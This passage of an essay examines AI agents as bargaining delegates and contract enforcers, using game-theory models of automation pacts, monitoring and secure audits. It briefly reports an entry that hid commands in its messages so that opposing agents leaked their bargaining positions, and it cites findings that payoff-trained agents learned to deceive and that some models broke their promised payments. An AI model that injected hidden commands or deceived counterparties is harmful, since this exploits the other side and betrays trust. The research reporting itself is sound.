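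Agents that had to search did worse as the list of results grew. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they saw. They also favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may search more thoroughly, but better search would not remove the incentive to misstate a limit.

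Haggling also involves a trade-off between reaching more deals and getting more from each one. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan puts the total for the published study at more than 180,000. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value with the other side. Firm A faced much the same choice, because a higher offer closes more deals but earns less on each.

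The entry that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Those agents rated it among the worst to deal with. A delegate's knowledge of its principal's true limit makes verification attractive, but an opponent who can trick the delegate can learn that limit. The overall winner told its agent to prepare at length and guard its notes. That agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created.

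Knowing what the other side wants is not enough to find such gains. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what their partners valued. The agents understood it early and accurately, but the informed side didn't reliably do better, and opening offers largely determined the final terms. Making the agents state what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the agreements more efficient. These results favour using a mediator that hears both sides and calculates the best package, because two agents negotiating by chat may never find it.

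In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. The theorem predicts some shortfall, so an agent that scores below 100% did not necessarily bargain badly.

### Stronger and weaker delegates

The experiment closest to real life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded on their behalf without human approval. In the run whose deals were carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later met to exchange the goods. One received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

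In two parallel runs, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. Opus agents made about two more deals per person. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

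Employees who got worse deals mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. Employees rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. These were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and a firm that sells to strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak delegate.

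Anthropic notes that its results resemble those of Zhu and colleagues (2025), who studied how a model's size affects its ability to negotiate. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites their work as part of the early evidence that the less capable agent predictably loses.

Krier suggests "agent vouchers", modelled on Swedish school vouchers, with generous credits for matters such as health care and none for parking disputes. People could instead receive a basic allowance of computing power to spend as they liked. Either would help someone who had no delegate, but the Haiku users had delegates and still got worse prices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses another remedy, credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, but suggests that no solution will be easy. It also notes that agents could weaken online platforms'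 current power over their users, so agents could either increase or reduce inequality overall.

A mediator with a fixed pricing rule would leave less room for skilled haggling, but each party would still want a delegate that was better at choosing what to report. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that this could start a race to the bottom. They build on Thomas Schelling's observation that a bargainer can gain by sending someone who is less desperate for a deal. People have a limited range of human negotiators to choose from, but they may be able to give an AI almost any preferences.

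Suppose the shirt makers have a gain of $100,000 to divide, and each can send a moderate delegate or a tough one. Two moderate delegates always agree and split it equally. When a tough delegate meets a moderate one, the tough delegate's owner gets $70,000 and the other owner gets $30,000. Two tough delegates reach a deal only 70% of the time, so each owner gets $35,000 on average. The table shows average gains in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

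| | B sends a moderate delegate | B sends a tough delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends a moderate delegate** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A sends a tough delegate** | 70, 30 | 35, 35 |

Both owners send tough delegates, and together they lose $30,000. The tools meant to end their wage race have created a new race between them. Training may push agents toward tough tactics even if nobody asks for them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that, across several training set-ups, agents trained to maximise their bargaining payoff learned to deceive. The owners could promise each other to send honest, moderate delegates, but each would then gain by secretly sending a tough one.

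## Commitment and the incentive to defect

Even if the shirt makers' delegates agree on decent wages, each owner would do better by breaking the deal, so the owners need something that binds them to it. When many firms are involved, another problem is that a firm may do even better by never signing.

### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a race with both problems. Firms replace workers with AI to save on wages, but workers are also customers, and they spend less when they lose their jobs. Each firm keeps everything it saves by laying off its workers, while most of the resulting lost sales fall on its rivals.

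Their model has N identical firms, each with L task-positions that either a worker or an AI system can fill. Firm i chooses a share αᵢ to automate. Each automated position saves s, the wage w minus the AI's cost c. Every further task is harder to hand over than the last, which adds a cost of kα²/2 per position. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of a laid-off worker's pay. Each layoff therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales, and the N firms share that loss equally. Firm i's profit is

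πᵢ = Π₀ + L[αᵢ(s − ℓ/N) − (k/2)αᵢ² − (ℓ/N) × (sum of the other firms' α)]

Π₀ is the firm's profit if nobody automates. The brackets contain, in order, the firm's saving less its own share of the sales it destroys, the cost of fitting the AI in, and the sales it loses to its rivals' layoffs. The firm doesn't control the last term, so its best α is the same whatever its rivals do, which makes racing a dominant strategy, as it was for the shirt makers.

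In one of their illustrations there are seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.30 and k = 1. Then s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.05. A firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task only just covers that 0.05, which happens at α = 0.65. If the seven owners chose one rate for everybody, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at α = 0.35. (That rate maximises profits alone, and giving any weight to workers' pay would lower it.)

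Putting these rates into the equation gives each firm's profit per task-position, measured from the level at which nobody automates:

| Situation | Profit |
|---|---|
| A firm that races while the other six restrain | 0.106 |
| Each firm if all seven restrain | 0.061 |
| Each firm if all seven race | 0.016 |
| A firm that restrains while the other six race | –0.029 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and racing costs the owners almost three quarters of what they could have gained. The owners know this, because in the model every firm can see exactly how layoffs reduce sales. More competition widens the gap between the two automation rates. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a monopolist, 0.175 for two firms and 0.30 for seven. Better AI can widen it further. If AI also raises output per task, each firm automates more to take customers from the others, but because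 they all do this, market shares don't change.

The model shows how such a trap could work, but it doesn't show that firms are in one. A λ of 0.5 is also very high for a single industry, since few workers spend half their pay on their own industry's products. In most industries, the lost sales would fall mainly on firms outside the industry, so a pact to prevent them would have to cover a large part of the economy.

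### Four obstacles to a pact

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the firms would not all come to an agreement, and AI bears on them unequally.

A promise of restraint is not self-enforcing. A firm that breaks its promise gains 0.045 per position, whether or not the other firms keep theirs. A more skilled negotiator can't change that gain, and only a penalty or lock worth more than 0.045 per position would remove the incentive to defect.

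Secondly, each firm harms the six others only a little, so no two firms have enough at stake to justify talks. The delegates that Krier imagines would help a great deal here, because seven firms, or seven hundred, could exchange proposals in an afternoon.

A third difficulty is that firms can't see how far their rivals have automated, so they can't write a rate of automation into an agreement and have an enforcer check it. AI auditors might change this if developers can make them hard to fool.

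Finally, automation is hard to undo. A firm that has paid for the systems and let its experienced staff go will not rehire them to appease angry rivals. Retaliation can sustain cooperation in repeated games, but here it comes too late to reverse the breach, and any firm that waits to automate in the meantime falls behind. AI does not reduce these sunk costs, but a device that prevented the breach would make them matter less.

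So AI could plausibly remove the transaction costs of negotiating among many parties, and perhaps the secrecy, but overcoming the temptation to cheat and the sunk costs would require a binding pact. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs, and they favour a tax on automation, which doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. But most of their case against agreements among firms concerns agreements that members can break. A binding pact would avoid that objection but face a different one.

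### Staying out

A full pact can fail even if a perfect commitment device ensures that every firm that signs keeps to the terms. Suppose six of seven firms sign. According to the paper's coalition result, M firms that maximise their joint profit will each automate (s − Mℓ/N)/k of their positions. For six firms that is 0.40, slightly more than the 0.35 they would choose if all seven signed, because they no longer count the harm they do to the outsider. The outsider automates 0.65 and earns 0.091, while each member earns 0.048. The outsider would have earned 0.061 by signing, so it stays out.

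The same arithmetic works for pacts of every size:

| Firms in the pact | Members automate | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.061 | – |

A member gains by leaving the pact if it would earn more as an outsider, with one fewer firm in the pact, than it earns now. In a pact of four, a member earns 0.028 and would earn 0.031 outside, so it leaves. In a pact of three, it earns 0.021 either way. No pact of more than three firms is stable, and a pact of three lowers the industry's average automation only from 0.65 to about 0.61.

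Adding more firms to the industry doesn't remove the incentive to defect. A firm that leaves a pact of M firms gains by automating freely, but it also loses because the remaining members stop counting the harm to it and automate more. The net gain is (ℓ/N)²/k × (M − 1)(M − 3)/2, which is zero at M = 3 and positive for any larger pact, however many firms the industry has. Economists who study climate treaties know this result well. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that at most three countries join a treaty when costs and benefits take a similar mathematical form.

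Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, turned this into a general objection to Coasean bargaining. They argued that if agreements are voluntary, people first decide whether to participate, and only participants can bargain. In their model of a public good, outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient even though enforcement costs nothing. Even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient outcome. This is a problem for the hope placed in AI, which could greatly reduce transaction costs but hardly eliminate them. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play the game, and the players also fell short of full efficiency.

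In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that negotiations between two people end efficiently in their model, but with more than two, some may stay away to free-ride on what the rest agree. If the rancher refuses to deal with the farmer, he has no other deal to benefit from. Examples with two parties therefore make private bargaining look better than it would be for an industry.

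The six members could offer to pay the seventh firm to join. It would want at least 0.030, the difference between the 0.091 it earns outside the agreement and the 0.061 it would earn inside. Its signature is worth about 0.083 to the six together, so they would gain by paying that amount. But then every firm would want to be the last to sign. If all seven insisted on 0.091, they would need 0.639 in total, and full cooperation yields only 0.429.

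### "Only if all of you sign"

A firm might make its promise depend on the others'. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates unconditional commitments from conditional ones and notes that only the conditional kind can overcome a prisoner's dilemma. In the shirt makers' case, if A binds itself to pay decent wages no matter what, B cuts wages and gets 4. If A instead binds itself to pay decent wages only if B does, and to cut them otherwise, B gets 3 by paying decent wages and 2 by cutting them. The paper adds that conditional commitments are harder to construct, because a party has to bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour instead of one act.

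In an assurance contract, each member of a group makes a pledge that takes effect only if enough others pledge too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kickstarter, which collects no money unless a project reaches its target. The paper suggests that AI agents could use similar contracts to fund projects or to hold back from risky activities. Many environmental treaties likewise come into force only after a minimum number of countries ratify them.

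Pledges can also come in steps. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) describes the Conditional Commitment Mechanism, in which each country states how much it will do for each level of effort by the others, and the mechanism picks the largest set of actions that satisfies every condition. Say country A will cut emissions by 10% if B cuts at least 10%, and by 20% if B cuts at least 20%. B will cut 10% if A does, and 15% if A cuts 20%. Cuts of 20% by A and 15% by B fail, because A will cut 20% only if B does too. Cuts of 10% each satisfy both countries' conditions, so both must make them. Under certain assumptions about preferences, the outcomes from which no group of countries would want to break away together are exactly those in which no group could do better on its own.

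Whether the seven firms have an incentive to sign the contract depends on how many signatures it needs to take effect. If it needs six, each firm would prefer to stay out while the other six sign. If it needs all seven, a single refusal returns every firm to 0.016, so each is clearly better off signing.

But the other six firms might not go back to racing if one refused to sign. They could immediately sign a new contract without it and earn 0.048 each instead of 0.016, while the firm that refused would earn 0.091. Refusing is the better bet if the firm's owner puts the chance of such a contract above 60%. An owner who says "I sign only if all sign" is threatening to give up 0.031 per position, and so has a strong incentive to back down when another firm refuses.

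The threat has some force, though, because each of the six is also tempted to refuse and hope that the remaining five sign. An outsider to a pact of five earns 0.066, which is more than the 0.061 from signing, but an outsider to a pact of four earns only 0.046. So refusing is better only if at least five of the other six sign, and an owner who expects the talks to end in a small pact or none should sign.

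A commitment device could make the threat firmer. The contract might bar its signatories from joining any smaller automation pact for five years if this one fails. Once six firms had signed, the seventh would get 0.061 by signing and 0.016 by refusing. But one stubborn or confused owner could then keep all seven racing for five years.

Harstad surveys a gentler approach, in which members respond to a country's refusal to join by doing what they would want to do anyway. When most countries join a climate treaty, the members prefer a long one. When some stay out, the members may prefer a short one, hoping more countries will join next time. Short treaties hurt everyone because countries invest less in clean technology, knowing that those that have already invested will get smaller emission allowances in the next round of talks. A country thinking of staying out therefore expects a worse treaty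 if it does, so more countries join. Harstad also notes that shallow agreements can attract more members than demanding ones.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional promises become circular when everyone makes them at once. If A will hold back only if B does, and B will hold back only if A does, each promise depends on the other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that such commitments are recursive and potentially infinite, and has agents learn to make simpler ones instead.

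In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way around the incentive to defect. Each player submits a program that will act for them and can read the other program's code before acting. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

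If both shirt makers submit CliqueBot, the programs match, both firms pay decent wages and each owner gets 3. If B's owner swaps in a program that cuts wages, A's CliqueBot detects the mismatch and cuts wages too, so B gets 2. Neither owner gains by switching, even though the firms meet only once and no court enforces their cooperation. The seven automating firms could do the same with a program that shows restraint if all seven programs are identical and races otherwise.

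CliqueBot is brittle, because two programs that would do exactly the same thing fail to cooperate if one has an extra comma. A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no other program can exploit it. In 2022 Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

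The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then it is true", it can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length therefore implies that such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues have since written the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

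Even when two programs can read each other's code, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on programs that cooperate. Real firms are also harder to inspect than two ten-line programs. In practice, an agent may know only that another runs on the same family of models, or may be able to ask it questions without seeing how it works. When Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the programs knew about one another, more transparency supported more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

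Language models can write such programs, but that doesn't make them trustworthy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit code in place of moves, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. According to research reviewed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agents that can simulate one another may cooperate when distrust is the only barrier, but they may also end up worse off because simulation makes new kinds of threat possible. A program can also bind a firm only if it controls the layoffs. More generally, Chan and colleagues point out that if a promise depends on what an agent will do, the agent's user can break the promise by shutting the agent down.

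### Smart contracts and AI arbitrators

Putting money at stake is an easier way to bind a firm. A smart contract is a program that pays out money when set conditions hold. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Each of the seven firms could deposit a bond in a smart contract and lose it if its automation went above 0.35. The bond has to exceed the 0.045 per position that a firm gains by cheating. For a firm with 1,000 positions and a yearly wage of $50,000 per position, that is $2.25 million a year.

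Locking up the money is easy, but the smart contract also needs data on how far the firm has automated. Chan and colleagues consider this the main limitation of smart contracts. Many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, and a smart contract can't enforce them without a reliable digital source for those facts.

People can also exploit the systems that carry out commitments. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) examines how this has happened on blockchains. The operators who add transactions to the ledger can see them beforehand and choose their order, so an operator can place its own trade just ahead of someone else's and take part of the gain. Most systems watched for cheating and punished it afterwards, because proving cryptographically that each commitment ran as promised took a lot of computation. Punishment fails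 as a deterrent when one successful cheat is worth more than the penalty. In one set of incidents, exploiting this kind of weakness caused a $20 million loss.

Vague terms are also hard to enforce with code. If four clerks retire and the remaining clerk does all the work with an AI assistant, it is unclear whether the firm has automated four positions. A program could count employees, but then a firm that laid people off because its orders had fallen would lose its bond. An AI arbitrator of the kind Forethought proposes could read the firm's records, hear its explanation and rule within minutes. It would have to rule predictably, so that owners knew what they were signing. It would also have to resist manipulation, since a firm might hide commands in what it submits, as the negotiating agent did in its messages.

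### Contracts between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares formal contracts with ones in ordinary language. In its test, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model play on a board of 16 coloured squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that colour. One player has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing. Each player is told to maximise its own score. Six models were tested on 80 boards. Both players could reach the corner without the other's help on 20 boards, neither could on another 20, and only the player with mostly red chips could on the remaining 40.

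In the main version, the players promised to pay for one another's later moves and could break those promises. On average, the models missed 32% of the payments that came due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 1% and Qwen-3-30B missed 94%.

With a formal trading contract, the players agreed on which squares each would cover for the other. Another model turned the agreement into a structured list, both players approved it, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. A player who didn't have the promised chips lost all their points. Averaged over all models and boards, the two players' joint score rose from 0.77 of the maximum without contracts to 0.89 with formal trading contracts.

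In the ordinary-language version, a judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided, without a written list, whether the agreement covered the move. This is a small case of AI arbitration. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with formal contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

Wyse and colleagues found the judge's rulings highly accurate, so the judge was not the problem. Both kinds of contract also covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed. Players with a formal contract usually went on to arrange the missing help, proposing three further deals per game, while those with an ordinary-language contract proposed 1.4. When the latter turned down a deal, they nearly always explained that the contract already covered what was needed. An informal agreement may thus do harm by making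 the parties think they have settled more than they have.

The boards on which the red player didn't need the blue one most closely resemble the problem of firms staying out of an agreement. On those boards, formal contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger player's. A firm in the stronger position would have little reason to sign. The models signed anyway, perhaps more out of habit than because their interests required it.

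These results come from a single, simple game in which two copies of the same model played each other and contracts were perfectly enforced. Most models had only one run per board and contract type. None of the models was near the frontier by late 2026. With only two players, there was also no way for two to make a pact while a third stayed out.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested different models against one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without help, recent models nearly always defected, and the group as a whole captured about 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the models could propose, vote on and sign contracts that attached payments to actions, they captured about 80%. A mediator that would act for those who handed over their decision, with its plan public in advance, brought the figure to about 70%. Playing the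 same partner repeatedly gave 59%. (The starting point is much lower than in CT-Bench mainly because Tewolde and colleagues count universal defection as zero, while many CT-Bench boards allow a decent score with no cooperation at all.)

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that kept shifting towards the more successful models, cooperation under contracts and mediators became almost complete. So these agents were cooperating out of self-interest, and pressure to be more selfish did not stop them. In theory, though, everyone could still reject the contract and defect, and no one would gain by changing alone. The largest game had only three players, so we can infer little from it about larger pacts.

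### Rushing to commit

Owners can use a device meant for keeping promises to commit to defecting instead. Suppose one of the seven owners, before any talks begin, publicly installs a system that will automate 65% of her firm whatever happens. The others can no longer change her mind, so their best reply is a pact of six, and she gets 0.091. If two owners do this, each of them gets 0.066, which is still more than the 0.061 from full cooperation. If three do it, each gets 0.046, and if all seven do, they are back at 0.016. Each owner therefore wants to be among the first two, and when committing takes only a moment, too many may do it before they learn what the others have done.

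Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete to commit first, because whoever does can often take nearly all the gains from a deal. This competition is called a commitment race. They warn that an agent might flood the network to stop a mediator from receiving the other agents' commitments.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how such a race might unfold between two AIs, Alice and Bob. DiGiovanni wrote it in June 2026 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between advanced AIs. Before bargaining starts, each AI can commit to some limits on how it will bargain, find out what the other has committed to, or spend time preparing. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's full program. It ends either with compatible demands or with incompatible ones that neither AI can take back. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob has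 locked in one for 70%, they reach no deal, and each does whatever it had planned for that case, such as walking away or fighting.

The two AIs can make conditional or partial commitments, so neither has to choose between a rigid demand and surrender. Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. She might commit early to some general norm of fairness and leave the details until she knows more. She might also refuse to look at what Bob has committed to. Bob gains from an aggressive commitment only if it can influence Alice, so he has less reason to make one if he can see that she won't learn of it. The danger is that Bob may also refuse to look, and then both would commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

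Another of DiGiovanni's examples is a renegotiation clause, which an AI would keep separate from its main demands. If Alice and Bob both had one, their programs could detect that demands for 50% and 70% are incompatible and move to a settlement that both prefer to a fight. The terms need care, because each would have more reason to open with a huge demand if a clash did them no harm. The model is qualitative and assumes only two parties, no private information and no reputations to protect, so it describes ways bargaining could go wrong without estimating how likely they are. Unlike most of the theory behind program equilibrium, it doesn't assume that the AIs will predict one another correctly.

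Commitments can also be mistaken. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its user and irrevocably commits her money to a project she doesn't support. Even a sensible agreement can become outdated. Harstad describes a trade-off in choosing how long a climate treaty should last, since short treaties discourage investment but nobody knows what the right emission caps will be several decades from now.

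The automation pact could become outdated in the same way. Suppose the seven firms lock in a rate of 0.35, and retraining then improves so much that laid-off workers recover 70% of their lost pay instead of 30%. Each layoff now costs the industry 0.15 in sales instead of 0.35, and the best common rate rises to 0.55. Firms stuck at 0.35 earn 0.131 per position, whereas they would earn 0.143 if they had never signed and had raced instead. A clause allowing the firms to revise the rate would prevent this. But if the clause also let six of them renegotiate the rule against signing without the seventh, the seventh would again have a reason to hold out.

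## Monitoring agreements

A bond won't deter a firm from breaking the automation pact unless someone can detect the breach. Without an auditor, each of the seven firms could watch only its own sales. When one firm raises its automation rate from 0.35 to 0.65, each rival loses sales worth 0.015 per task-position, or 1.5% of a worker's wage. A loss that small could go unnoticed in an ordinary bad month, and a rival that noticed it still wouldn't know which firm was responsible. With 70 firms, the loss would be only about 0.0017.

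If the firms deal with one another year after year, good enough monitoring may hold the pact together without a bond or a court.

### How much a monitor has to catch

Suppose the firms choose their automation rates again each period, and all go back to racing permanently once they catch a cheat. With the payoffs from the previous section, a cheat gains 0.045 per position in the period when it cheats and loses 0.045 in every period after the pact collapses.

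Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in a given period, and δ the weight that an owner puts on the next period's profit compared with this one's. A loss of 0.045 in every future period is worth 0.045 × (δ + δ² + …) today, which is 0.045δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

q × 0.045δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.045, or δq/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.9, a monitor that catches only 11% of cheating is enough (q = 0.11). At δ = 0.5, the monitor has to catch all of it. Below δ = 0.5, even perfect detection fails, because the owner cares too little about the future to give up the immediate gain from cheating.

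AI could make frequent checks affordable, which helps most with impatient owners. An owner who puts a weight of 0.4 on next year will cheat even if a perfect auditor comes once a year. The same owner puts a weight of about 0.93 on next month. If the firms check monthly and respond at once, they need to catch only 8% of cheats each month to deter this owner.

Monitors also sometimes accuse honest firms. If a false alarm ends the pact in 5% of periods, the expected gain from cooperating falls from 0.045/(1 − δ) to 0.045/(1 − 0.95δ). At δ = 0.9, the gain falls from 0.45 to 0.31, a loss of about 31%. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest firm has less future gain to protect and may be punished anyway. If f is the chance of a false alarm, q must be at least (1 − δ)/δ + 2f.

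| False alarms per period | Cheats the monitor must catch (δ = 0.9) | Gain lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 1% | 13% | 8% |
| 5% | 21% | 31% |
| 20% | 51% | 64% |

If the false-alarm rate is above about 44%, no monitor can sustain the pact, even one that catches every cheat. Frequent checks make this worse because each check can trigger a false alarm. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate each month has a 46% chance of wrongly ending the pact within a year. For owners who value next year at 0.9 times this year, it would destroy about 85% of the pact's value.

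The firms could respond to an alarm more gently, by racing for two periods and then returning to the pact. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and δ = 0.9, they would lose 8% of the gain instead of 31%. But a milder penalty deters less, so the monitor would have to catch about 69% of cheats. Better detection is therefore useful even when a crude monitor would deter cheating, because it lets the firms use the milder penalty and lose less to false alarms.

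This analysis assumes that firms can change their automation rates each period, but in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model they choose only once. Because automation is hard to undo, a false alarm may do permanent damage. Rivals may also need years to build their own AI systems, and the cheating firm keeps its extra profit until they do. At δ = 0.9, cheating is profitable if rivals take seven periods to respond, even if they are certain to detect it. An auditor would help more by spotting a large order for AI systems or a draft redundancy notice before anyone lost their job.

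Small breaches are harder to deter than full ones. Raising automation from 0.35 to 0.40 is only a sixth of a full breach, which would take it to 0.65, but it brings 31% of the gain because firms automate the easiest tasks first. A monitor that catches 15% of full breaches, and proportionally fewer small ones, deters a firm from going to 0.65 but not from going to 0.40.

The same tension between patience and information appears in a much wider class of games. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any equilibrium

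gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies over the course of play. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probability of each signal a monitor might see. For an alarm that either goes off or doesn't, detectability equals (q − f)²/[f(1 − f)], where q is the probability that the alarm goes off for a cheating firm and f is the probability that it goes off for an honest one. An alarm that goes off for 90% of cheating firms and 5% of honest firms has a detectability of 15.2. If it went off for half of honest firms instead, its detectability would be 0.64.

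Cooperation in large groups depends on how much information is available about each member. *Repeated games with many players*, by Sugaya and Wolitzky, shows that cooperation is impossible if the information per member is far too low compared with the rate at which players discount the future. An auditor inside every firm would supply about as much information per firm in an industry of 700 firms as in one of seven, whereas total industry sales would reveal less about each firm as the number of firms grew.

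Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a given set of signals supports the widest range of outcomes when only a neutral mediator sees them. If a firm learned that an alarm was about to end the pact, it would have an incentive to cheat before the pact ended. Keeping an auditor's findings private for a time can therefore help preserve the pact, as well as protect the firms' secrets.

### An audit without disclosure

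Payroll files and supplier contracts would show how far a firm had automated, but they would also show its rivals what it pays and what it plans to make. With confidential verification, the rivals would see only the verdict. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype of such a system at ARIA. For one of the seven firms, an audit of this kind would go as follows:

1. The firm computes a digital fingerprint of each file in its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the list and gives it to the auditor.
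2. The auditor, an AI agent, starts up in a sealed part of a computer. Both sides check that it is running the program they agreed on, whose code is public.
3. The other firms send questions, such as whether the firm has automated more than 35% of its positions. The audited firm limits their number, to 40 for example.
4. The auditor searches and reads the files. If one doesn't match its fingerprint, the audit stops.
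5. The other firms receive a signed answer, which can only be "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The audited firm gets an encrypted log of the auditor's reasoning, which it can produce in court.
6. The auditor's working memory disappears when the session ends.

Each answer carries at most two bits, so the answers to 40 questions reveal no more than 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, but enough to expose sensitive facts about a business. With ten questions of the form "Is it above 500?", a rival could find the exact headcount of a firm with up to 1,000 employees. Rowstron suggests an extension that would let the audited firm approve each question first, and a pact among competitors would need it.

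The sealed part of the computer is a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's operating system can't read it. In a process called remote attestation, the processor can also use a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing a fingerprint of the program inside. Whoever requests the report includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes using enclaves for checks on AI developers.

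An enclave keeps outsiders from looking in, but the AI inside can still reveal secrets in its answers. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) trained a language model to resist requests for private text and added a monitor that rewrites answers that reveal secrets. Their system leaked very little in three test applications, and the model lost less than 6 percentage points of performance on other tasks. Purely cryptographic methods could hide the data without an enclave, but they take hundreds of seconds to produce each token (a word or piece of a word).

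### Sharing information and then forgetting it

Deleting data after an audit has uses beyond privacy. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder that it did so. An AI agent in an enclave could come close to this, because others can check that its program deletes what it learned.

One example concerns two countries on the brink of war. Each might prefer a settlement if it knew how strong the other was, but a country that reveals its weapons and tactics helps its enemy to attack. If each could send a general to inspect the other's base, negotiate and then forget what he saw, they could settle based on their actual strengths without giving away an advantage.

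A seller can even earn more by forgetting what customers bought. Suppose a pharmacist offers the same customer one pill a day for two days, and the customer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the pharmacist remembers a sale, he will charge more the next day. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the pharmacist starts at a price of 0.3, doubles it after a sale, and earns 0.45 on average. A pharmacist who is known to forget charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average.

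The same approach applies to the sale of inventions. A buyer won't pay for an idea unseen, but once the inventor explains it, the buyer can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents negotiate for both sides inside an enclave. If they fail to agree, the enclave deletes everything they exchanged, so the inventor's agent can safely disclose the whole idea.

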